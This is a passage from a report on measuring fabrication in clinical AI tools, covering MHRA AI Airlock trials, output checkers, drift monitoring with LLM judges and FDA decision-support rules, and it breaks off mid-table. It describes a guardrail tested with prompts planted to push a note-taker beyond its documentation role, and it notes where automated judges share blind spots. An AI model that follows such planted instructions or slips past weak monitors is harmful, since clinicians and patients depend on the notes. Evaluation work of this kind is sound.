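The regulator's two reports give different sizes for the first test, though both count zero fabrications. The workshop report gives 333 SmartGuideline answers, which would make the refusal rate 10.5%, and the final report gives 413. Neither report explains the difference, but 333 plus ChatGPT-4o's 80 makes 413, so someone may have mistaken the total for SmartGuideline's share.

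A tool that produces no fabrications in a test may still fabricate sometimes. If it fabricates in a share p of its answers, its chance of producing no fabrications in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 436 answers, that is about 0.7%, or one fabrication in every 145 answers. A tool with that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no fabrications in a test of this size. If doctors asked it 1,000 questions a day, it could give about seven fabricated answers daily without contradicting the trial. That rate is still far lower than that of the baseline, ChatGPT-4o, whose true rate is estimated from the same trial at between about 3.5% and 7.8%.

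The size of the improvement depends on which errors are counted. Of ChatGPT-4o's 23 fabricated answers, 12 contained correct information that the source material did not support, 7 contained false information and 8 cited the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one group. Someone who holds that every statement needs a source will count all 23, while someone who cares only about false medical information will count 7, or 1.6% of all answers. A split of seven to zero would still be unlikely to arise by chance (about 1 in 65), but it is a much smaller gap than the headline figure.

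Nor does the trial show how much of the gain came from retrieval. SmartGuideline differed from the chatbot in its collection, in its strict rules about when to refuse, and in always choosing the likeliest next token. To separate these, AutoMedica would have to run its own model with the same rules and without the collection. The trial is good evidence for the product and weaker evidence for the theory behind it. (AutoMedica also used it to score the tool's clinical risk and repeatability, which matter more to people who want error rates than to people who want sources.)

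### Printing the source's own words

In RAG, a language model still rewords the retrieved passages, and Ive and colleagues think this step reintroduces errors. Their preferred system numbers every line of a guideline and has the model return only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. An ordinary program then prints those lines, so the model writes none of the answer and cannot invent a dose.

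Three clinicians, all co-authors, graded this system's answers to 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospital. They found no major omissions and judged 62.5% of the answers just right. Most of the others contained more than the doctor needed. Four answers were irrelevant, so the system can still pick the wrong lines even though it cannot fabricate them.

The method worked less well on long documents. On full NICE guidelines, the answers that GPT-5-mini selected averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. Answers that long might save a busy doctor little time over reading the guideline itself. Ive and colleagues also tried asking for the smallest safe set of sentences. On the hospital questions, this gave much shorter answers, but 16.7% of them left out something major.

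On those long guidelines, an indirect design usually recovered more of the important medical terms. One model drafts an answer from memory, and a second looks for guideline sentences that support or correct it. The reader sees only the guideline sentences, but the search for them still depends on the first model's memory, which is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to keep that memory out of the process.

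### Checking the draft afterwards

A model that writes consultation notes doesn't need to search for sources, because the developer can give it the whole transcript. It can still write things that nobody said, so Tortus, the company behind the study of 450 notes, runs a checker called the Shell over each draft.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account of how it works. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and with the context, which is anything the doctor has typed into a box during the consultation. It flags content that neither supports, then removes it or revises it to fit the evidence. A revision has to pass the check again before it goes into the note, because rewriting could introduce a new fabrication.

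The same comparison gives a score. Software splits the note into pieces and tests each for entailment, that is, whether the sources support it:

entailment precision = supported pieces ÷ all pieces

The invented urinary infection note had four sentences, and the transcript fully supported two, so its precision is 0.5. But a program could also split the note into seven facts. The transcript supports "Takes ramipril 5 mg daily" but not "for high blood pressure", and it supports the antibiotic and its dose but not "for seven days". Five of the seven facts have support, so the same note's precision is now 0.71. Comparing scores from two companies therefore means little unless both split their notes in the same way.

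The checker deletes "for high blood pressure", which was true, and changes seven days to three. Precision rises to 1.0, but the patient's reaction to penicillin is still missing because this check, too, starts from the note. Many automated reviewers have the same limitation. A safety prompt printed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has the judge consider "each thing in the note" that differs in wording from the transcript, so it doesn't cover an allergy the note omits.

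A statement can also be false even when a line in the source supports it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial note-takers and found a consultation in which the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back. Two of the products recorded the treatment as care the patient had received. A checker that stops at the first matching line would miss the later retraction and pass the statement.

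Reviewers also have to decide how much inference to allow. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes that a judge accept direct statements, paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference" that a trained clinician would draw from the symptoms. Drugs, doses, frequencies and durations must still have an equivalent in the source, so this rule correctly rejects the seven-day course. High blood pressure is harder to judge, because nothing in the patient's symptoms points to it but many doctors would infer it from the ramipril. A strict judge helps keep guesses like this out of the record, but it also gives the doctor many warnings about ordinary medical shorthand.

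The wording of a reviewing model's instructions can matter more than the notes it reviews. When Fox and colleagues changed only that wording and kept the suspected errors and evidence the same, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Automating part of the check can reduce this dependence on judgement. In the design in *Beyond WER* (2026), which is meant for consultations with heavy background noise, the model must attach a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry. The model then removes unsupported content in a second role. Finally, an ordinary program discards any quotation that does not appear exactly in the transcript, and blanks the most critical entries if they have no quotation left. The program catches every invented quotation, but it does not check whether a genuine quotation supports the entry beside it. *Beyond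 WER* acknowledges that the design makes notes less complete in return for making them traceable.

### What Tortus measured

Tortus tested the Shell and a second safeguard, the Context Guardrail, in the second phase of the Airlock in 2025-26. The guardrail screens what the doctor types for instructions outside the tool's job, such as a request to recommend treatment. The company ran each consultation with the safeguards on and off. It modelled the effects on 100 simulated consultations and on real ones. It used 1,745 real consultations to measure precision and 580 to measure the share of notes containing unsupported content that could affect care, which is shown in the last two columns below.

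| Safeguards on | Precision, simulated | Precision, real | Notes with consequential unsupported content, simulated | The same, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.979 | 0.970 | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 0.984 | 0.971 | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.997 | 0.990 | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.989 | 10% | 20% |

In the simulated consultations, precision rose from 0.979 to 0.998, so the unsupported share of a note fell about tenfold, from 2.1% to 0.2%. In real consultations, it fell from 3.0% to 1.1%. At 1.1%, a note of 40 pieces would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one unsupported piece if errors were independent, and a lower chance if they cluster.

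Nearly all of the improvement came from the Shell. The guardrail helped in the simulations because Tortus had planted a prompt in each one, such as a request to include the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. Doctors rarely type such prompts in practice, and the guardrail made no detectable difference in real consultations. The rise from 17% to 20% with the guardrail added to the Shell could easily be due to chance.

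Real notes had higher precision when doctors had typed some context, which they did in 15% of consultations. This is partly because an examination finding that the doctor never said aloud has no support in the transcript, but counts as supported once the doctor types it in.

The last two columns measure what Tortus calls drift from intended purpose. Its product is a documentation tool in the lowest-risk class of medical device, and the company wanted to know whether fabrications could make it influence clinical decisions, which might put it in a higher class. For each unsupported piece of a note, a language model, GPT-5.2, answered three yes-or-no questions: could it lead to a diagnosis being made or changed, could it change a prescription, and could it affect care in any other way? A note was counted if any of its unsupported pieces received at least one yes.

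Two of the examples show how fabrications differ in seriousness. In the much more worrying one, a note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos at work. Nobody had said this, and it might steer a doctor away from diagnosing an occupational lung disease. In the other, a note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had not given.

GPT-5.2 seems to have judged that almost every unsupported statement could affect care. With both safeguards off, 3.0% of the average real note had no support, and 2.9% had no support and could affect care. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, but they are so close that the second measure can have added little to the first. In the company's earlier study, human reviewers rated only 44% of fabrications as major. The difference may be due to the instructions, which told GPT-5.2 to assume that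 no clinician would review the note and included a third question that covers nearly any effect on care. In the simulations with both safeguards on, 12% of notes had a problem in that third category, against 1% for prescriptions and 0.3% for diagnoses. (The 12% is inconsistent with the table, where only 10% of notes have any problem.) The 20% therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that one real note in five could change a patient's treatment.

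It is also debatable whether this is drift. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) treats the 39% as evidence that a model's behaviour alone can take a product outside its intended purpose. But the measure groups invented details, such as a denial of asbestos exposure, with suggested diagnoses. A tool that invents such a denial is still producing documentation, although badly, whereas one that starts to suggest diagnoses is performing a new function.

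Tortus ran these tests on its own product, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* states that participants pay for their own studies. The company first planned to have clinicians apply the three-question rubric to a set of notes, but it was short of time and used a language model, GPT-5.2, instead. It had little choice with the real consultations, because it had set up the test so that nobody saw or stored the patients' data. This protected privacy, but it also meant that no clinician could check GPT-5.2's answers against the notes.

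The precision scores have a related weakness. The Shell removes what an automated check finds unsupported, and another automated check then scores the result. If the two work in similar ways, the second will tend to miss the same fabrications as the first. MHRA raised the same worry about the Philips test in the pilot, where one language model graded another, and called it "circularity". The Shell very probably reduces fabrication, since the effect is large and appears in both settings. The size of the reduction is less certain until people check a sample by hand.

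### When the source is at fault

The main objection to this view is that all of these methods assume the source is correct, whether it is a transcript or a guideline. Participants at the Airlock workshop with Tortus gave the example of speech recognition that turns "pain since CT" into "pain since C tea". If the software transcribes the wrong drug name, the note will repeat it, the check will find it in the transcript, and measured precision will still be perfect. For this reason, some participants wanted hospitals to keep the audio as the final record of what was said.

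A guideline collection can be out of date. Lewis and colleagues' system holds the guidelines as they stood on 16 July 2025. If NICE has since withdrawn a recommendation, the system will still find it, quote it accurately and link to it. According to iatroX, this is easy to fix because someone can replace the document in the library and the tool will use the new version immediately, without retraining the model. This is a real advantage over a model's memory, where nobody can locate an old dose. But someone must notice the change and remove the old text, and if the tool searches many overlapping documents, they must find every copy.

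Bias is harder to fix by maintenance. When 19 trainee GPs tried SmartGuideline, 28% of those who rated its answers saw potential for bias. In discussion, the trainees were less concerned about the model than about the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations. AutoMedica protected against bias mainly by using high-quality sources. That keeps out the prejudices of the open internet, but it can't correct a guideline whose evidence came mostly from one group of patients. The developers' best answer is that a doctor who can see which guideline an answer relies on can at least ask whether it fits the patient.

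Collections also have gaps. The 30 healthcare professionals whom AutoMedica consulted in west London said that a useful tool would have to include their own hospital's guidance as well as national guidance. Developers can add local documents, and iatroX advertises this as a strength. No collection covers every patient, though, and under this view the tool should decline to answer when it has no relevant source.

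In practice, a model given approved sources may not keep to them. OncoFlow, the breast cancer tool in the Airlock's pilot, retrieves sections of guidelines before it suggests treatments. Its developers reported a fabrication rate of 3.4% and found that the tool tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines contained nothing specific. People at the pilot's workshop on fabrication also worried that a model would fall back on its general knowledge when its approved sources ran out. The resulting answer may be correct, which makes the lapse harder to spot.

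SmartGuideline's trial provides little evidence about whether the tool declines to answer when its library lacks the information, because AutoMedica drew the questions from NICE guidance and the BNF, the same publications that fill the library. A better test would be to remove some documents from the library, ask the questions they used to answer, and count how often the tool declines.

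## The view that measured error on the intended task is what counts

Some reviewers think a tool should be judged by tests of what it does, whatever its design, such as removing documents and counting refusals. They care less about whether every sentence has a source than about how often the tool makes a harmful mistake in its intended job, and whether anyone would notice if that rate rose.

Medicine often accepts drugs and devices because they work, without a full explanation of how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics work. Participants in the Airlock's pilot pointed out to the MHRA that many devices already in use, some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable.

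Measuring errors also catches problems that checking sources can miss, such as the unsafe answers that Lewis and colleagues' system gave while following its guidelines.

The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, whereas tests of clinical language models mostly count errors in text. A supplier can also replace the model inside a tool, whereas a tablet's composition stays the same. A reviewer who relies on measured error therefore needs a sound test before release and a way to repeat it afterwards.

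### Building the test

AutoMedica's trial of SmartGuideline against ChatGPT-4o borrowed much of its design from drug trials. Its main safety measure was the rate of fabrication, and its main measure of benefit was the rate of accurate answers.

The number of answers needed depends on the difference the trial is meant to detect. AutoMedica expected no fabrications from SmartGuideline and about 5% from ChatGPT-4o. It wanted a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and accepted a 5% risk of finding a difference where none existed. A standard approximation for the size of each group is:

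n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected error rates, 1.96 reflects the 5% risk and 1.28 the 90% chance. With rates of 0 and 0.05, n is about 200. AutoMedica's calculation gave 203, and it ended up with 436 answers from each tool. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, distinguishing two good tools whose rates are close takes far more answers. If one fabricated in 1% of answers and the other in 2%, each group would need about 3,100.

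A trial with a weak comparator is therefore cheap to run, but it may not answer the buyer's question. A hospital wants to know whether doctors make fewer mistakes with SmartGuideline than when they look up the guideline themselves. MHRA reports that AutoMedica lacked the time and resources to compare the tool with ordinary clinical work. The trial shows that SmartGuideline fabricates less than a general chatbot, which is useful but easier to achieve than an improvement on ordinary clinical work.

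Blinding keeps people's expectations out of the results. AutoMedica's doctors worked blind, although a refusal might have identified SmartGuideline. Blinding the graders matters even more, because they decide what counts as an error. MHRA doesn't mention whether they worked blind.

The graders were to classify each fabrication as major or minor, and any major one triggered a root-cause analysis, an investigation of how the error arose. This matters because a wrong citation and a wrong dose need different fixes. All six of ChatGPT-4o's fabrications in the first test were major. For the later test, MHRA breaks down the 23 fabrications by cause but doesn't say how many were major. Its account of each test also lacks a figure for accurate answers, the trial's main measure of benefit. This is a serious gap because a tool can avoid fabrication and still give a poor answer.

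### Turning errors into a risk score

A reviewer can't judge from an error rate alone whether a tool is safe enough. Device manufacturers usually assess this using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A manufacturer lists the possible hazards, estimates the risk of each, compares that risk with its own criteria, and keeps checking after release.

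AutoMedica scored likelihood and severity on numbered scales and multiplied them:

risk score = likelihood × severity

These are its scores for the later test.

| Tool | Type of error | Observed rate | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | Fabrication | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| SmartGuideline | Refusal or missing answer | 1.1% | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Fabrication | 5.3% | 3 | 3 |
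| ChatGPT-4o | Refusal or missing answer | 0.7% | 2 | 1 |

AutoMedica then multiplied each tool's highest likelihood by its highest severity. ChatGPT-4o scored 9 (3 × 3), which counted as high clinical risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1), which counted as low.

SmartGuideline almost certainly deserves the better score, but the size of the gap depends on choices that another company could make differently. The most questionable choice was to give SmartGuideline's fabrications a severity of 1 because it had produced none. Severity should measure how bad the harm would be if the error happened. An invented dose is as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from a chatbot, so both tools should get a 3, which raises SmartGuideline's total from 2 to 6.

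The likelihood scale matters just as much. AutoMedica treated a 5% fabrication rate as moderate. Suppose another company gave the top score, 5, to anything that happens more than once in 1,000 uses. That would be a reasonable threshold for a tool that answers thousands of questions a day. ChatGPT-4o's fabrications and both tools' refusals would then score 5 for likelihood. If any fabrication had a severity of 3, the two tools would tie at 15, even though one had fabricated 23 times and the other never had.

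The scores tie because combining the two maximums pairs the likelihood of SmartGuideline's refusals with the severity of fabrications it did not produce. Scoring each hazard separately avoids this. On AutoMedica's own likelihood scale, fabrication would score 1 × 3 = 3 for SmartGuideline and 3 × 3 = 9 for ChatGPT-4o. Even then, someone has to decide whether 9 is too high. Some companies might call it medium on a five-by-five grid, where the maximum is 25. When MHRA reviewed ISO 14971 and its companion guidance for AI, it found little help with setting such thresholds.

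All of these scores also equate the chance of an error with the chance of harm. Whether a fabrication hurts anyone depends partly on whether the doctor spots it. Participants at the workshop on fabrication told MHRA that current risk frameworks don't account for how easily users can detect these errors. An obviously absurd dose and a plausible wrong one could therefore get the same score, although the plausible one is more likely to reach a patient.

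### Asking the same question ten times

If a tool's output varies, one good answer is little evidence that the next will be good. In AutoMedica's repeatability test, software compared the 10,000 answers that SmartGuideline gave to 1,000 questions.

Two of the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that texts share. SmartGuideline scored 0.58 and 0.69 on these, where 1 means identical wording. It scored 94% and 97% on the other two, BERT and SBERT, which turn texts into vectors to compare their meanings. MHRA bases its view that the answers varied mainly in phrasing on these scores.

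That is probably true of most answers, but these measures can miss the variation that would hurt someone. The invented urinary infection note contains the false sentence "Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily prescribed for seven days." If another run gave three days, eight of the nine words would match, so the word-overlap score would be high even though the treatment is different. If it gave "A week of nitrofurantoin, 100 mg every morning and evening", only three words would match, although the treatment is the same. Scores based on meaning are more reliable for the rewording, but they are often high for the first pair too, because both sentences are about the same drug and dose.

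Averages also hide rare failures. If 990 questions got stable answers and the other ten got a different dose on every other run, the average similarity would barely change. A more useful safety test would extract the drug, dose, duration and referral advice from each answer, then count the questions for which any of these changed between runs.

One of AutoMedica's results is hard to interpret. MHRA gives a "semantic entropy" of 7 and takes it to mean that exact wording varied a lot, but semantic entropy usually measures variation in meaning. In its simplest form, software groups answers with the same meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups. With ten answers, the result can't exceed about 3.3 (the base-2 logarithm of 10), so AutoMedica must have calculated something else. AutoMedica also postponed a planned similarity test with GPT-4o because of the cost, and MHRA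 gives no repeatability scores for a comparison model.

### Safe Summarisation and the new model

Test results for one version of a tool may not hold for the next. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, used the Airlock's second phase to test whether it could detect a change in its own tool after an update. The tool, Safe Summarisation, condenses the notes from a hospital stay into four sections: what the patient reported, what staff found, their assessment and the plan. A language model first copies relevant quotations from the notes, and an ordinary program checks that they match the originals. The model then writes the summary from the quotations, and a clinician accepts it, edits it or sends it back for a complete rewrite.

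NHS England tested the tool on synthetic notes, which it had revised after clinicians criticised early versions as too wordy and unrealistic in structure. An automated judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the summaries on five measures. Groundedness was the share of sentences that the notes directly supported, and completeness was the share of necessary points that the summary covered. The judge scored the other three measures, conciseness, readability and toxicity (insulting or threatening language), from 0 to 1.

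The judge that scores completeness also selects which points are necessary, so NHS England developed another check based on clinicians' views. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, covering matters such as the presenting complaint, past illnesses and travel. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the meaning of the two answers. A similarity above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, 0.4 to 0.7 as a partial match, and anything lower goes to a human. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is zero.

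One of the 49 questions covers allergies and adverse drug reactions, so it would have caught the missing penicillin rash in the worked example. The method is weaker on wrong details, because "three days" and "seven days" may look similar enough to pass. It also can't detect errors on subjects the questions don't cover.

To simulate an update, NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool and ran it on two weeks of notes. It compared the old and new scores on each measure with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

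D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F_old(x) is the share of old summaries that score x or less, and F_new(x) is the same share for the new ones. If 30% of the old summaries and 50% of the new ones score 0.8 or less for readability, the gap at that point is 0.2. Under the test, a gap is significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

The new model's summaries were more complete and more concise, but less readable. The other measures did not change significantly. NHS England had specified beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse, so the update failed. NHS England then read some of the low-scoring summaries and the judge's comments, and concluded that the new model was making summaries less clear by packing in more information.

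Whether that matters depends on the reader. NHS England had told the judge to assess readability for someone without clinical training, so medical jargon lowered the score. But the tool's main users are clinicians and hospital administrators, and a doctor might prefer the denser summary. People still had to decide whether the change the test detected was for the worse.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100 summaries from each model, the largest gap has to reach about 19 percentage points to count as significant, but with 10,000 from each, about 2 points is enough. MHRA similarly concludes from the Airlock's second phase that a statistically significant change is not necessarily clinically important. Using several measures also makes false alarms more likely. If three measures vary independently and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an update that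 changes nothing will trigger at least one alarm about 14% of the time.

### What the monitoring missed

NHS England also ran one set of notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times to see how much the scores varied without any update. Groundedness stayed at 1.0 and toxicity at 0. Readability and conciseness were usually high but occasionally much lower, and completeness varied widely. NHS England concluded that its completeness measure was probably inadequate, which weakens the finding that the new model's summaries were more complete.

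NHS England took the constant groundedness score as a sign that the tool's safeguards were working. They may well have been working, but a judge too lenient to flag small departures from the notes would have produced the same result. NHS England had not calibrated the judge against clinicians. Planting known fabrications in some summaries would show which explanation was right.

NHS England also tested whether monitoring could detect a change in the patients by introducing an invented disease into the notes halfway through a four-week period. None of the measures changed in response. The summariser could infer enough from the surrounding symptoms to write a reasonable summary, and the disease was also new to the judge. Completeness fell only after NHS England removed the symptoms and other context from the notes, leaving just the name of the disease.

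That first result is partly reassuring, because the summaries may have stayed good. But it also means the monitoring would not warn anyone if the summariser and the judge misunderstood a new disease in the same way. NHS England suggests watching for unusual inputs and getting quick feedback from users instead. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at a February 2026 workshop raised the same concern about shared blind spots. They also thought most changes of underlying model were too risky for a manufacturer to make under a plan agreed in advance. NHS England was less worried about its own update because both models came from the same family.

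NHS England had planned to grade the severity of errors and to check for bias, but did neither. The largest gap is the lack of severity grades, without which NHS England can track how often its judge finds a problem, but not whether the problems could hurt patients.

### How low is low enough

Nobody has agreed on an acceptable fabrication rate for clinical tools. Participants at the pilot's workshop on fabrication suggested to MHRA that a maximum could be set before approval and monitored afterwards, but they did not propose a number. Some wanted to sort uses into three groups instead. Language models would always need human oversight where an error could be severe, would draft notes and summaries under close supervision, and would have more freedom in low-risk work such as administration.

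Human performance is the obvious standard for judging a tool's errors. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription, and that the severity of an error often becomes clear only later. The MHRA concludes that reviewers should compare a tool with current practice in the same field. That is sensible, because demanding perfection could exclude a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the clinicians it helps. But the comparison requires measuring clinicians' errors by the same rules, which few studies do.

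Even when reviewers agree on how many errors a tool makes, they still have to choose a unit for the error rate. In the case study it wrote for MHRA, NHS England says that counting errors per note makes long, complex notes look worse, while counting errors per word lets padding lower the rate. A 400-word summary with two critical errors has five per 1,000 words. If the tool stretches the same content to 800 words, the rate halves but the patient is no safer. NHS England therefore recommends counting critical errors per document. This is better for anyone who has to sign the document, provided the reviewer also reports its length.

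### When makers measure their own tools

The companies and public bodies that build these tools usually choose the test data as well as the measures. MHRA staff did not see the datasets used in the Airlock pilot and could not confirm that the data met the legal definition of appropriate clinical data. The regulator considered this acceptable because the programme was meant to explore problems in regulation, not to approve products. SmartGuideline's result of zero fabrications therefore comes from tests on AutoMedica's own data.

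Even an honestly run test can differ from practice. NHS England acknowledges that, in this testing, Safe Summarisation has not been tried on real patients' notes or with clinicians under time pressure. The Airlock's experts warned that manufacturers may prepare for artificial situations and miss the variety of ordinary use, as with the Tortus guardrail that helped only in simulations. An independent set of test cases would help, and MHRA recommends independent datasets for assessing AI diagnostic tests. But any fixed set goes out of date as patients and products change, and updating it changes the standard reviewers use to compare versions.

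Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, used its own measures of error in its advertising. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and potentially deceptive to hospitals, and announced a settlement that he described as the first of its kind.

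The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance that requires Pieces, if it advertises such a measure, to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate and said the agreement was not a financial settlement. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only its hallucination rate and would expire after five years. No court decided whether the rate was correct.

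Showing that it was correct would have taken a huge test. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checked outputs with no severe fabrications. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours. An automated judge could check the outputs faster, but the result would then depend on how many severe errors the judge missed.

The figure could mean very different things depending on its unit and the definition of "severe." One severe fabrication per 100,000 sentences would mean one in every 2,500 notes, if each note had 40 sentences. The Tortus study found major fabrications in 0.65% of sentences, 650 times that rate, though with an older model and its own definition of "major." Once a company publishes its definition, a hospital can at least repeat the count on its own records. If it checked 300 notes and found no severe fabrications, it could rule out a rate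 above about 1% of notes. That limit is a thousand times higher than one in 100,000 notes.

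## The view that the clinician should be able to check the basis for the output

A hospital may know that fewer than 1% of its notes contain a severe fabrication and still not know which ones. The treating doctor is usually best placed to find them, because they have examined the patient, know things that never reached the record, and are responsible for the decision. Some reviewers therefore consider a tool acceptable if its users can check the basis for its output and don't have to rely on the output itself.

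The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. A doctor checking a consultation note was in the room minutes earlier and will probably remember prescribing three days of antibiotics, not seven. Someone using a guideline tool can judge whether the advice suits the patient, but may have asked because they didn't know the guideline. Record summaries are the hardest case, since the doctor may never have met the patient and wants the summary to avoid reading years of notes.

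### Four criteria in American law

The US Congress wrote a version of this view into law in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, decision-support software escapes that definition if it meets four criteria:

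1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
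4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. A tool that fails one is still legal, but FDA can regulate it as a device. An app that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, even if it clearly explains the basis for its advice.

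The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for, so doctors don't have to check the basis for the output in practice, and the developer doesn't have to show that they do. The government can withdraw the exemption if it finds that a type of software is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must first publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments, and consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis.

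### What FDA asks developers to disclose

FDA explains how it reads the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and a developer can take another approach if professionals can still review the basis. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its label give:

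- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies.

FDA also wants the output itself to include relevant facts about the patient and to flag anything unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value. A label can't do this because it is the same for every patient. The developer should put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the doctor. FDA expects an adequate explanation even when the software is proprietary.

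Two of FDA's examples show how much a tool's regulatory status depends on disclosure. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both using the patient's diagnosis and demographics and the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. FDA exempts the chemotherapy tool because it identifies the full study reports, picks out the studies that best match the patient and gives the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression tool does none of this, so FDA treats it as a device. FDA doesn't mention how often either ranking is right. Its general recommendations cover validation results, but these examples suggest that a developer could take a tool out of device regulation by showing more of its sources, without making it more accurate.

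### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the third criterion, FDA expects software to inform a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of treatment options qualifies, but a specific instruction does not. Under the January 2026 guidance, when only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that recommends it, provided the tool meets the criteria in every other way. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation of the 2022 version. Because the change concerns enforcement, FDA could reverse it without a change in the law.

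One of FDA's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Another is software that condenses a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then revises and finalises. The allowance would not apply if this software analysed the scan itself. The second example closely resembles AutoImpression, the Philips tool in the Airlock pilot.

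Allowing tools to give a single recommendation creates a problem with language models. A tool might offer one antibiotic because the guideline lists only one, or because it has left out two alternatives, and the output can be the same sentence in both cases. The doctor can tell which happened only by seeing the guideline passage, so the looser rule on single recommendations makes the fourth criterion more important.

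FDA still does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke can therefore benefit from the allowance for single recommendations, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The multi-agent system for emergency stroke treatment would almost certainly fail the criterion too, even if it cited its sources carefully.

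Earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a reason to fail the third criterion. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version had removed most of that language but left at least one reference, and FDA deleted leftover wording of this kind in a correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

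### What "the basis" means for a language model

The FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method, and never mentions language models. Its recommendations fit software that turns a known set of inputs into a score or a ranked list. For a language model, "the basis" could mean the passages it retrieved, the patient data it used, the text its developer trained it on, or the results of its tests.

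Retrieved passages are most useful for checking advice that comes from a guideline. For such advice, it doesn't matter much whether the model drew on the passage. If the guideline supports the recommendation and the doctor has read it, the doctor is relying on the guideline.

Doctors are most likely to have better information than the tool about the patient. A doctor may know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, or that a diagnosis in the record was later ruled out. A doctor using a record summariser also needs to know which documents the model received. Epic's tool, for example, used only a small share of the available notes on average. A list of the notes it used would help a doctor more than a general description of the software.

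Information about training data is much less helpful. The FDA wants professionals to be able to judge whether the data represents their own patients. That makes sense for its example of software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinical sites, which fails the fourth criterion partly because the developer doesn't say how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. But a general language model learns from an enormous mixture of text, and a company that licenses one may not know what that text included. Even if the company did know, a doctor could learn almost nothing from a complete list about whether a particular dose was right.

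Validation results show how often the tool has been wrong on similar questions. A doctor can use them to decide how carefully to check, particularly if the developer reports separate results for groups such as children or people with kidney disease. But even if a tool is right 99% of the time, these results don't identify which answers are wrong. To check a particular answer, the doctor needs the source passages and the patient data.

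### One guideline answer

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the urinary infection asks a guideline tool, connected to her record, which antibiotic to give. The patient, guideline and test results are all invented. The tool outputs "Consider nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days." By itself, this sentence fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor can only accept it or look up the guideline separately. The following disclosures would probably meet the criterion.

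| FDA's recommendation | What the tool or label shows | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
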